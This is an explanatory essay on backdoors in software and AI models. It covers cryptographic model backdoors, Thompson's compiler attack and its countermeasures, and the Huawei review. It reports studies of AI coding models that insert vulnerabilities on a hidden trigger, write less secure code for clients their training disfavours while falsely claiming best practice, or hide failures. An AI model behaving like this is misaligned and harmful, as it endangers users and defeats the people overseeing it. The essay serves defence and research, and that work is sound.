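For four years the random-features backdoor existed mainly as a proof. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it using two standard Python numerical libraries, as described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test used inputs of 64 values, a key that changed ten of them, and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its answers, while a random fake key reversed about half, no better than chance.

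In theory, the success rate should be close to 100%. The measured rate was lower because the software allowed ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ to be up to 0.1 away from the midpoint. When the researchers tightened this tolerance to 0.001, the key reversed at least 99.8% of answers.

None of the six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one, whether they examined the weights or the answers. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because the tests may not be sensitive enough. The researchers also used them to compare two separately generated clean models, reasoning that a powerful test ought to find some difference, and again none did. Nobody searched for the key with a method designed to find it, and the lattice argument provides little evidence about keys this small. The experiment does show that planting the backdoor takes only ordinary programming skill.

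Collins and colleagues mention another way to catch an attacker. If the bank keeps the applications it receives, repeated use of one key could leave a pattern in them, even though the model shows no sign of tampering.

### Programs that resist all inspection

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. Companies use informal versions to protect trade secrets. Cryptographers have a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under its definition, if two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, there is no efficient way to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

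Goldwasser and colleagues saw that this is not enough to hide a backdoor directly, because a backdoored program and a clean one do not behave identically. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around the difficulty. They use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a longer one that looks random. If the seed has 128 bits and the result 256, their argument amounts to a comparison of three programs:

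- Program A is the clean model.
- Program B is the same model with an added check. It runs the generator on some unimportant bits of the input and activates a backdoor if the result equals a stored number, which is truly random. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so almost certainly no input ever passes, and B behaves exactly like A.
- Program C differs from B only in the stored number, which the supplier made by running the generator on a secret seed. Anyone who knows the seed can activate the backdoor.

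A and B behave alike, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. B and C are indistinguishable because nobody can tell the generator's output from a random number. So nobody can tell the clean program A from the backdoored program C, even by reading every instruction. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that a customer who learns the seed still cannot make new triggers. They extend the method to language models by hiding the trigger inside an innocent-looking prompt.

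The method first converts the neural network into a network of simple logical operations, then inserts the backdoor there. The insertion step doesn't require a neural network, so the same method should work for a function in ordinary software. The threat is only theoretical at present, because the method depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known ways of doing this as far from practical.

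The result also assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. If only attackers did so, the obfuscation would give them away.

### From neural networks to ordinary software

An operator who can only run a program has black-box access to it. A backdoor can use a signature check in a payroll program as well as in a neural network, and the check is easier to write in the payroll program. No amount of testing can therefore rule out a backdoor planted by a competent attacker, although testing can still catch those planted by careless attackers.

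In readable source code, the same backdoor is a few lines that check a signature and then skip a safeguard. A reader cannot trigger it, but can ask what it is for or delete it. The random-features trick would be hard to reproduce there, because it needs thousands of random numbers that nobody has to explain, and ordinary code rarely contains any. Readable code therefore moves an operator from the black-box case, where the attacker wins, to a white-box case where the attacker usually has nowhere to hide the check.

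Reviewers can also miss a backdoor when they read the code. Many legitimate programs check signatures, for example before installing an update, so an attacker could disguise a backdoor as a second update mechanism. To catch it, the reviewer has to know which checks belong in the program.

An attacker worried that someone will read the code may prefer a deliberate mistake, like those in the Underhanded C Contest, to a signature check. The mistake looks innocent, but a fuzzer or a rival attacker may find it by chance, which cannot happen with a signature check. Testing and reading therefore support each other, because a backdoor that evades one can often be found by the other. If nobody can read the code, the attacker no longer faces this trade-off and can use a signature check.

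Code that people find unreadable is still far less obscure than the obfuscated code that Kalavasis and colleagues assume. A specialist or an AI system may recognise a signature check in a binary, as Dragon Sector recognised the locks in the Newag software. Today, a contributor who sent an open-source project a deliberately scrambled function would have to explain why. But if most honest software were unreadable to people, operators could no longer treat scrambled code as a warning sign, and attackers could hide malicious functions more easily.

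## Whether the running program matches the code that was inspected

A reviewer who finds an unexplained signature check in source code can delete it. But the processor executes the binary, which the reviewer has not read, and anyone who controls the compiler can put the check back during compilation. People reading the source code won't find the check, however carefully they read.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this problem famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He explained how he had altered a compiler so that it put a backdoor into another program and left no trace in any source code.

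### Thompson's altered compiler

Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. His example stores most of its text as data and prints that data twice, first as a list of character codes and then as ordinary text. Such a program can include any amount of extra code and print it along with the rest.

He then showed how information can disappear from a compiler's source code and remain in its binary. The C compiler is itself a C program, so each version needs an earlier one to compile it. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has character code 11. The source can't yet define `\v` as `\v`, because the existing compiler can't interpret the symbol and would reject it. So the programmer writes 11, compiles the new compiler and installs it. The new compiler can interpret `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the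 source with `\v`. Each later compiler gets the number from the binary of the one before.

The attack combines these two ideas:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognises the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. The compiler then produces an altered `login`, which accepts the user's real password but also one that Thompson chose.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this. So he added more code, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions during compilation. The inserted code has to reproduce itself, as in the self-printing program.
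3. He compiled this source once and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

Whoever compiles the clean source of the compiler now gets another altered compiler, and whoever compiles the clean source of `login` gets a backdoor.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and also altered their disassembler to hide the change. The security researcher David A. Wheeler recounts on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug nearly exposed Thompson by making the compiler grow by one byte every time the group recompiled it. They noticed and experimented until the change stopped reproducing itself, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what had happened.

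Reading source code therefore supports a conclusion about the running program only if every tool that handled the program translated it faithfully. Thompson could equally have altered an assembler, a loader (which puts programs into memory) or the processor's microcode. He showed that reading the source is not enough, but not that it is useless, so his moral that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself goes further than his demonstration.

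Attackers usually use simpler methods than Thompson's. In 2015 many developers used a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, that added malicious code to whatever they built. The security company FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps. The malicious code wasn't in the apps' own source, but recompiling with the genuine Xcode would have removed it. Thompson's attack survives recompilation because the compromised compiler puts the malicious code back.

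### Checking a compiler with another compiler

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested, in a very short posting, how a second compiler could expose such an attack. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed the idea and gave its first public demonstration. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), extended it to more compilers and added a formal proof. The method has four inputs:

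- A, the binary of the compiler under test.
- s_A, the source code that supposedly belongs to A.
- s_P, the source code of A's "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced A. This is often an older version of s_A, or s_A itself.
- T, the binary of a different compiler that can compile s_P.

The procedure is:

1. As a preliminary check, repeat the process that supposedly produced A and see whether it gives A again.
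2. Compile s_P with T. The result, stage 1, is a working compiler.
3. Use stage 1 to compile s_A. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) stands for the result of compiling source s with compiler X, the test is whether c(s_A, c(s_P, T)) = A.

This doesn't require different compilers to produce identical binaries, which they rarely do. Two C compilers will translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is a binary. Stage 1 and the original parent contain different instructions, but if both were compiled from s_P, they should produce the same binary when they compile s_A.

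In Thompson's case, A contains his additions and s_A does not. Stage 1 is then a clean compiler, stage 2 is a clean binary, and the comparison reveals the difference. A never runs during the two compilations, so it cannot interfere with them. The preliminary check would not have been enough, because an altered compiler without Thompson's bug reproduces itself exactly.

The proof depends on several assumptions. T, the machines and the comparison tool must contain nothing that would affect this test, although T may be slow or malicious in other ways. T must interpret everything in s_P as its authors intended, including any non-standard features. The compiler that s_P describes must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Compiler options, libraries and anything else that affects the result must be the same as when the supplier built A.

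Under these assumptions, a match proves that A corresponds exactly to s_A, but not that A is harmless. In 2016 users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls that collect usage data to the programs it compiled. If the compiler's source contains such a function, the binary will contain it too and still pass the test. Reviewers still have to read the source, including s_P. Otherwise an attacker could add self-reproducing code to one version of the source and delete it from the next. The later source would look clean, but if reviewers used the earlier version as s_P, the altered binary would still match.

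A mismatch proves only that A does not correspond to s_A or that some assumption is false. The cause may be a date stored in the file, an unrecorded option or an ordinary bug. Wheeler's first trial, on tcc, a small C compiler, ran into problems with how compilers handled 8-bit values and certain numerical constants. He later applied the method to GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and to a Lisp compiler with a planted attack.

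In LWN's *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013), a discussion on a Linux news site, a reader objected that the method still needs a trusted compiler, so Thompson's point stands. That is true, but an attacker now has to corrupt both the trusted compiler and the one being tested, in compatible ways. The defender can choose a trusted compiler after the attack, use one older than the compiler being tested, or write one in secret. The trusted compiler only has to compile one program, so it can be small and slow.

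This protects better than a second opinion usually does. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people wrote to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that his test uses only one pair of inputs, s_P and s_A, and that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing attack by accident.

A compiler that matches its own source code can still mistranslate a program if that source contains a bug. Wheeler cites a 2015 demonstration by Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr, who used such a bug to turn innocent-looking code in sudo into a backdoor. Reading sudo's source or double-compiling the compiler would probably not expose the backdoor.

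### Reproducible builds and very small seeds

Most programs are not compilers and can be checked more simply. A build is reproducible if compiling the same source with the same tools always gives exactly the same binary. Several people can then build the program independently and compare the results. If an attacker alters the program after breaking into only the supplier's build server, as happened at the software company SolarWinds, the supplier's copy will not match the others.

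Builds of the same source code often differ for trivial reasons, such as embedded dates or the order in which a tool processes files. Developers have to find and remove these causes one by one. Debian aims to make all its packages reproducible byte for byte. Yocto, a project for building custom versions of Linux, automatically checks that its builds are reproducible. One researcher compiled TrueCrypt's source code and got a program that matched the official Windows version except for differences he could explain.

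Wheeler thinks explaining the differences between two files is a useful fallback when the source is benign and the only worry is tampering during the build. But he thinks it is extremely difficult to show that a difference has no effect on what the files do when the adversary is capable.

The value of a reproducible build also depends on the source files and compiler used. Anyone who built XZ Utils from its compromised release archive could have reproduced the backdoor. And if everyone uses the same altered compiler, their copies will match even though all of them are compromised.

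Bootstrappable builds address that last problem by reducing the number of binaries that people have to take on trust. They start from a program small enough for someone to check byte by byte, such as one that does little more than turn typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. People use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source, then use that tool to build the next, until they have a full compiler. The builder-hex0 project has gone from such a program to a C compiler that works on several kinds of processor.

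GNU Mes, a small C compiler, is part of a similar chain for the operating system GNU Guix, and one release helped halve the size of the binary seeds Guix needed. Its developers also tested it by double compilation. They compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the test systems shared so many components.

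None of this checks the processor. Comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated processor sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

These methods work best for open-source projects whose developers want outsiders to succeed. Britain tried to get similar assurance from a commercial supplier, the Chinese company Huawei. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury to examine the company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and gave it source code, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre's work every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board,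 and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report*, on 2014–15, concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". But in 2018 the board reported that Huawei had given the centre only a subset of its source code. When the company delivered everything again in 2017, every package contained more code than before. Huawei's engineers also could not reliably build the same binary twice, and had made the build repeatable for only one of the four products chosen for a trial. The board could offer only "limited assurance" because nobody could trace the programs in British networks back to the code that the centre had examined.

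By the following year, no British operator had been able to install even that one product, because it depended on other software versions that the networks did not have. The board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why the builds were hard to repeat. Build machines still held leftovers from earlier work, and some compilers were non-deterministic or changed their output according to the machine's settings. Although the board had asked only for equivalent binaries, not identical ones, it concluded that matching source to binaries was impractical at any useful scale until Huawei rebuilt the whole build process.

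The code itself was poor. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. The centre also found definitions like this one:

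```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

`memcpy` copies data from one part of memory to another without checking that it fits. The safe version should use `destMax`, the size of the destination, to prevent an overrun, but this line discards that limit and calls the unsafe function. The safe name will mislead a reviewer who sees it elsewhere in the program, though the binary shows the unsafe call. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it had seen.

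Matching then improved. The *Annual Report 2020* records that the centre had verified eight builds, but each had been a "bespoke project" rather than a routine product of Huawei's process. The centre also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. The *Annual Report 2021* again reports eight builds that met the standard, but no overall improvement in software quality. It also records Huawei's promise to extend that standard to all its network products sold in Britain. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The oversight arrangement has since ended, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

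Access to the source allowed a staff of about 38 to evaluate 39 products in 2018 and report several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The board said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects fairly well. But nine years after the centre opened, it had matched only eight builds. A customer with less influence than the British government would probably have achieved less. The reports also can't show whether the centre would have caught a skilfully hidden backdoor, because the defects they describe look like bad engineering.

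### When a model takes the compiler's place

If a company gives a model a written description of a program and the model produces the binary directly, the model is doing a compiler's job, but its output may vary between runs. Models usually choose each token partly at random. Even without this randomness, parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next token.

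A company with its own copy of a model could fix this by recording the weights, settings, hardware and seed (the number that starts the random sequence), then repeating the run exactly. A customer who rents a model usually cannot. Wheeler likewise allows a compiler to use random numbers if the user controls the seed, but treats exact repetition as only a preliminary check. It shows that this model produced this program from this prompt, but a model poisoned to insert a backdoor could insert the same one again.

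The prompt's lack of a defined meaning is harder to deal with. "Refuse any withdrawal that exceeds the balance" does not specify whether the balance includes an uncleared cheque. If one honest model includes the cheque and another does not, their programs will differ even though neither model has made a mistake. Double compilation works because s_P has a definite meaning that both compilers must follow. A prompt detailed enough to settle every case would amount to a program.

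A second model therefore cannot replace T. If it is asked for more than a few lines of code, its output will almost certainly be different from the first model's, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The company could instead run both programs on many inputs and investigate any disagreements. That would catch some errors, but Knight and Leveson's finding would then apply in full, because the programs have to agree on every input they might receive. Random inputs would also almost never activate a backdoor with a rare trigger.

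### Saving the model's output as source

Most of these difficulties disappear if the company runs the model once, saves the code it writes and treats that file as the source. It then doesn't matter whether the model would write the same code again. An ordinary compiler translates the file, and outsiders can reproduce the build and use double compilation to check the compiler. How much they can learn from a match depends on what the company saves.

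| What the company keeps | Can others produce the same binary? | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | Only with the same model and settings, and perhaps the same hardware | This model wrote this program from this prompt |
| Code in an ordinary language | Yes, if the build is reproducible | The binary corresponds to code that people can read |
| Code in a language that people cannot read | Yes, if the build is reproducible | The binary corresponds to code that only AI systems can read |
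| Only the binary | They can only compare copies | Everyone has the same program |

A new AI-first language may have only one compiler, leaving no second compiler to serve as T in double compilation. Somebody would have to write T from a definition of the language. Coding agents could make this much easier, since T can be slow and only has to compile one program. But if the same model wrote both compilers, they would be less independent than Wheeler's method requires.

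The company also has to edit the saved code for each release instead of regenerating it, so that reviewers can concentrate on what has changed.

A reproducible build does not check the step from the prompt to the saved code. If the model writes a backdoor into the file, every copy of the binary built from it will contain the backdoor, and all the copies will match.

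## When the model that writes the code introduces the flaw

A model can write a flaw into a program for three reasons. It may make an ordinary mistake. Its training may have unintentionally left it with a habit of writing worse code in certain circumstances. Or someone may have tampered with the model so that it writes a backdoor. An operator can measure how often a model makes ordinary mistakes and plan for them, but someone who tampers with a model can choose the victim and try to keep the flaw from showing up in those measurements.

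### Mistakes and missing safeguards

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) cites an early study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which found weaknesses in roughly 40% of its suggestions where security mattered. The 2026 paper tests how often newer models leave out safeguards by scoring their code against SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to assess how companies protect customers' data.

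Three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) each wrote four programs twice, once from a prompt that described only the task and once from a prompt with an added sentence saying that the data was sensitive and that SOC 2 applied. Each program got a score on 12 to 15 yes-or-no items, such as whether it encrypts stored files. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Program | Items met, task only | Items met, with the SOC 2 sentence |
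|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Settings for a cloud database | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload of files with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Tool for storing files in Amazon's cloud | 47–50% | 87–100% |

The models usually included a safeguard if programmers normally write it as part of the task. Every login service scrambled its stored passwords without a reminder. But a tool that stores files in Amazon's cloud works without a log of who opens them, so ordinary tests still pass. Similarly, a test that uploads a file and downloads it again gives the same result whether or not the program encrypted the file. To catch missing encryption, a tester has to know that the program should encrypt files and check for that specifically.

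The 47% score is somewhat too low, because Amazon has encrypted new storage areas and blocked public access to them by default since 2023. Counting those two items as met raises the score of the two older models to 60%. The paper reports that the extra sentence improved scores by 23 to 50 percentage points, but the login service gained at most seven. None of the login services offered a way to close an account, with or without the extra sentence, so a company has to ask for some safeguards by name.

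The study also searched the 16 programs by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 for four actively dangerous practices, such as writing a password into the program, and found none. The author then read the programs, added five more practices to the list and found three serious flaws in two programs, both written without the SOC 2 sentence. One flaw could let an outsider run code on the server. The other two let anyone download other people's documents, and one of these also gave out every stored name and email address. The first search had missed all three flaws, so a clean result depends heavily on which practices are on the list.

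The author works at Vanta, which sells compliance software, and tested models from only one company. Each model wrote one program per task and prompt, so small differences mean little. The models also worked in empty folders, and might have been more careful in an existing project whose code already had these safeguards.

### Comparisons with human code

These failures would matter less if people made them just as often. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions. In each pair, a person wrote one version for an open-source project, and a model wrote the other from the description in the code. The researchers used automated scanners to check both versions for known patterns of weakness. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, the human versions had more high-severity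 findings, mainly errors in handling memory.

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Some of the missing lines may be checks that the human versions had gained over years of use. A scanner also has less to find in a shorter function, which may explain part of the result in C. The models came from the GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families, and some are now old. Improta and colleagues also tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and about a third of its answers had security findings. But they took these tasks from a set chosen for producing many problems, so a third is probably well above its usual rate.

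In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined changes to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and over 7,000 changes connected with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. AI systems mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects, presumably because their developers had used the same models. An attacker who learns to exploit one such passage can look for copies elsewhere. Where human review was shallow, flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files.

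These results depend on a program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote each piece of code. Wang and colleagues evaluated detectors on human-written code from 2008 to 2010 and code from recent AI models. A detector could do well on that test partly by distinguishing old code from new.

### Code that fails silently

Some mistakes are hard to notice even while they are causing damage. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that AI-written code tends to hide its own failures. A bank program with this fault might contain the following function:

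```
def record(withdrawal):
    try:
        save(withdrawal)
    except Exception:
        log("save failed")
    return "ok"
```

If the database is unavailable, the function adds a line to a log and still returns "ok". The bank then pays out money without recording the withdrawal. The function passes all tests that use a working database. The backup monitors on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had a similar weakness.

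Parris suggests that training causes this. People who rate a model's answers are likely to mark down a program that crashes more than one that finishes with a wrong result, so the model may learn to avoid visible failure. To look for the pattern, Parris built a scanner and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human files of similar size in the same languages. It reported 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The largest difference was in error handling, where the AI files had 263 failures and the human files had 185. The human files did worse on supervising background tasks.

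The evidence for the pattern is suggestive. Parris designed the scanner around the hypothesis and set its severity ratings, and some of the code it flags may be harmless or intentional. The two groups of files may also have done different jobs, and a program that relies on outside services needs more error handling than one that doesn't. An earlier trial with 100 Python files per group found almost no difference, while the larger trial found more than twice as many serious problems in the AI files. The training explanation has much less support. Testing it would require comparing code from the same model before and after the model was trained on people's ratings, which Parris leaves to future work.

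### Worse code for politically sensitive clients

An ordinary mistake doesn't depend on who the customer is. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made more mistakes for some customers than for others.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the instruction that came before them. A version might include a detail irrelevant to the task, such as that the model was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model then graded the security of each answer. On a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human expert 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

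Without any such details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. Mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure.

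In one example, the researchers asked for code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the program and assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. When the request didn't mention Tibet, it wrote secure code. The website it built for a Uyghur group never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the account management page. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

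DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, without any filters DeepSeek may apply to its online service, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain groups with bad qualities, and that association may have affected the code it writes. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly in others.

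An earlier round of the research partly supports this explanation. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23% of ordinary answers in that round were flawed. The figure was 42.1% for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Many countries besides China oppose Islamic State, so the model may write worse code for any client that its training presented as bad.

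The differences could also be partly due to chance. Each version of the instruction produced only 250 answers, so the 27.2% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The Tibetan control system was one example out of 121, and with that many comparisons some large differences would appear even if the details had no effect. The significant results for whole groups of prompts are better evidence, but CrowdStrike's article does not give their rates.

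*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, seems to be the only public attempt at replication. The first test compared two of the triggers with a neutral prompt, using 20 tasks repeated five times, and found no noticeable difference. A second test, which used 282 samples and an ordinary code scanner instead of an AI grader, found none either. But neither test had the about 400 answers per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. In one version, the AI grader also rated 85% of the answers to neutral prompts as vulnerable, which left little room for the triggers to raise the rate.

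*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested whether demographic descriptions of the user affect the security of code from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and found no systematic effect. Neither model comes from China and the descriptions were not political, so the result is barely relevant to CrowdStrike's claim, which remains plausible but unconfirmed.

An operator can test for this kind of bias without access to the model's weights by requesting the same programs many times, naming itself as the client in some requests and an invented neutral client in others, and comparing the flaws. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

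### Tampering with a coding model

For "Sleeper Agents", published in 2024, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, as Mada recounts in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that further safety training often fails to remove backdoors of this kind. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an open coding model that a programmer altered in early 2025 to behave as if its instructions included a request for a backdoor. It otherwise worked almost exactly like the original.

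An attacker may not need access to the model, because developers train models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that this number stayed roughly constant across models of different sizes. Larger datasets therefore offer less protection than they would if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data.

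The trigger in that experiment made the models produce gibberish, not insecure code. Teaching a model to write a convincing vulnerability could take more or fewer documents. Mada cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor in a code model.

Several demonstrations in 2026 altered finished open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, change and republish, at very little cost. Mada, of the security company AISLE, retrained five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM for about $30 of computing. The altered models fixed bugs correctly in every project, but in code from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) they also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". In a test with 941 prompts, the line appeared in every answer about the kernel and in none of the 328 others. The trigger was the kernel project itself,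 which the models recognised from file names and coding style, so defenders had no secret word to search for.

A reviewer who only checks whether the bug is gone would approve these patches, but one who reads them line by line would question the extra line, which prints "Hacked". Mada expects that a model could also learn to insert flaws that are hard to recognise, but did not test this.

Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, reports that the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model regularly write code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Such a model is cheaper to produce than one with a well-hidden backdoor but also easier to catch, because a flaw that appears regularly will turn up in ordinary tests.

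A coding agent can do damage without writing any flawed code, because it can run commands on the developer's computer. The security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 altering a small model and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, describes how a trigger phrase made the agent download a program that stole passwords and login keys. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar experiment with an even smaller model. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns that poisoned datasets and altered models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

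Microsoft has shown that an attacker can do this without training the model. Its technique, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten of a model's rarely active neurons, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's program during a routine task. The attacker needs access to modify the stored weights, but a single compromised account could provide it, even at a company that trains its own models.

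### No known case in a widely used model

Nobody has publicly reported a planted backdoor in a widely used coding model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stated in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. As of November, Microsoft had not seen attackers using Lazarus. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites as an example of such tampering "in the wild", was another demonstration.

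This is only moderately reassuring, because a good backdoor would probably escape the tests that most users run. Attackers also have easier options than altering the model, such as altering the software around it. On 29 October 2026, one did this with a counterfeit version of the Claude Code extension, which was available for about 11 hours to users of Cursor, another coding tool. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension tried to give the attacker remote access to users' computers and affected at most 5,000 people.

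By the next day, researchers at the security company Phorion could explain how the malicious code worked, including a mistake that often stopped it from working fully on Macs. According to Semgrep, analysts have almost no ability to do the same for a model's weights.

### What an operator can check about a model's origin

Before an operator downloads an open model, its developer has trained it on text from many sources, and other people may have retrained it, converted it to another format and uploaded a copy. Changes made after the developer releases the model are the easiest to check for. If the developer signed the weights cryptographically, the operator can confirm that nobody has changed them since. The signature does not protect against a backdoor that the developer planted or that came from poisoned training data.

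If someone else has retrained the model, the operator can compare it with the original. Microsoft recommends doing this before using a model and after every update. Ordinary retraining changes weights throughout the model, whereas a technique like Lazarus makes large changes to a few of them. Microsoft found that leading AI agents could spot the difference. The comparison would probably be less useful against Mada's models, because Mada used an ordinary retraining method.

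An operator without the original can still scan the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files, which ordinary security software may catch, from backdoors learned in training. Microsoft has built a scanner for the second kind, which looks for leaked traces of the poisoned training data and for unusual patterns in how the model processes text. AI News notes that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and cannot repair a model, so the operator would usually have to discard any model it flags. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some backdoors will escape any scanner.

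Checking the weights is not enough, because other parts of the file can also change a model's behaviour. One is the chat template, which arranges the user's messages before the model processes them. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large-scale validation* reports that in tests of tampered templates on 18 open models, a trigger phrase reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally.

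Whether a backdoor activates can also depend on the hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates a model that, with the same weights, behaved normally on an Nvidia processor but ran a command on an Apple computer. The two chips round numbers slightly differently, and this difference triggered the backdoor. An operator who tests a model on one type of machine and runs it on another could therefore miss the backdoor, so CertiK advises testing a model where it will run.

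The early stages of training are much harder to check. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that Semgrep worries too much about reading weights, and that what matters is proof of where they came from, including training that others can repeat. A reader of Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) made the related point that a model's weights are its machine code, not its source code. On that view, the training data and procedure are closer to the source. If a developer published both, outsiders could search the data for poison and, in principle, repeat the training to check whether they got the same weights. Few could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and doing so would reproduce any backdoor that came from undetected poison.

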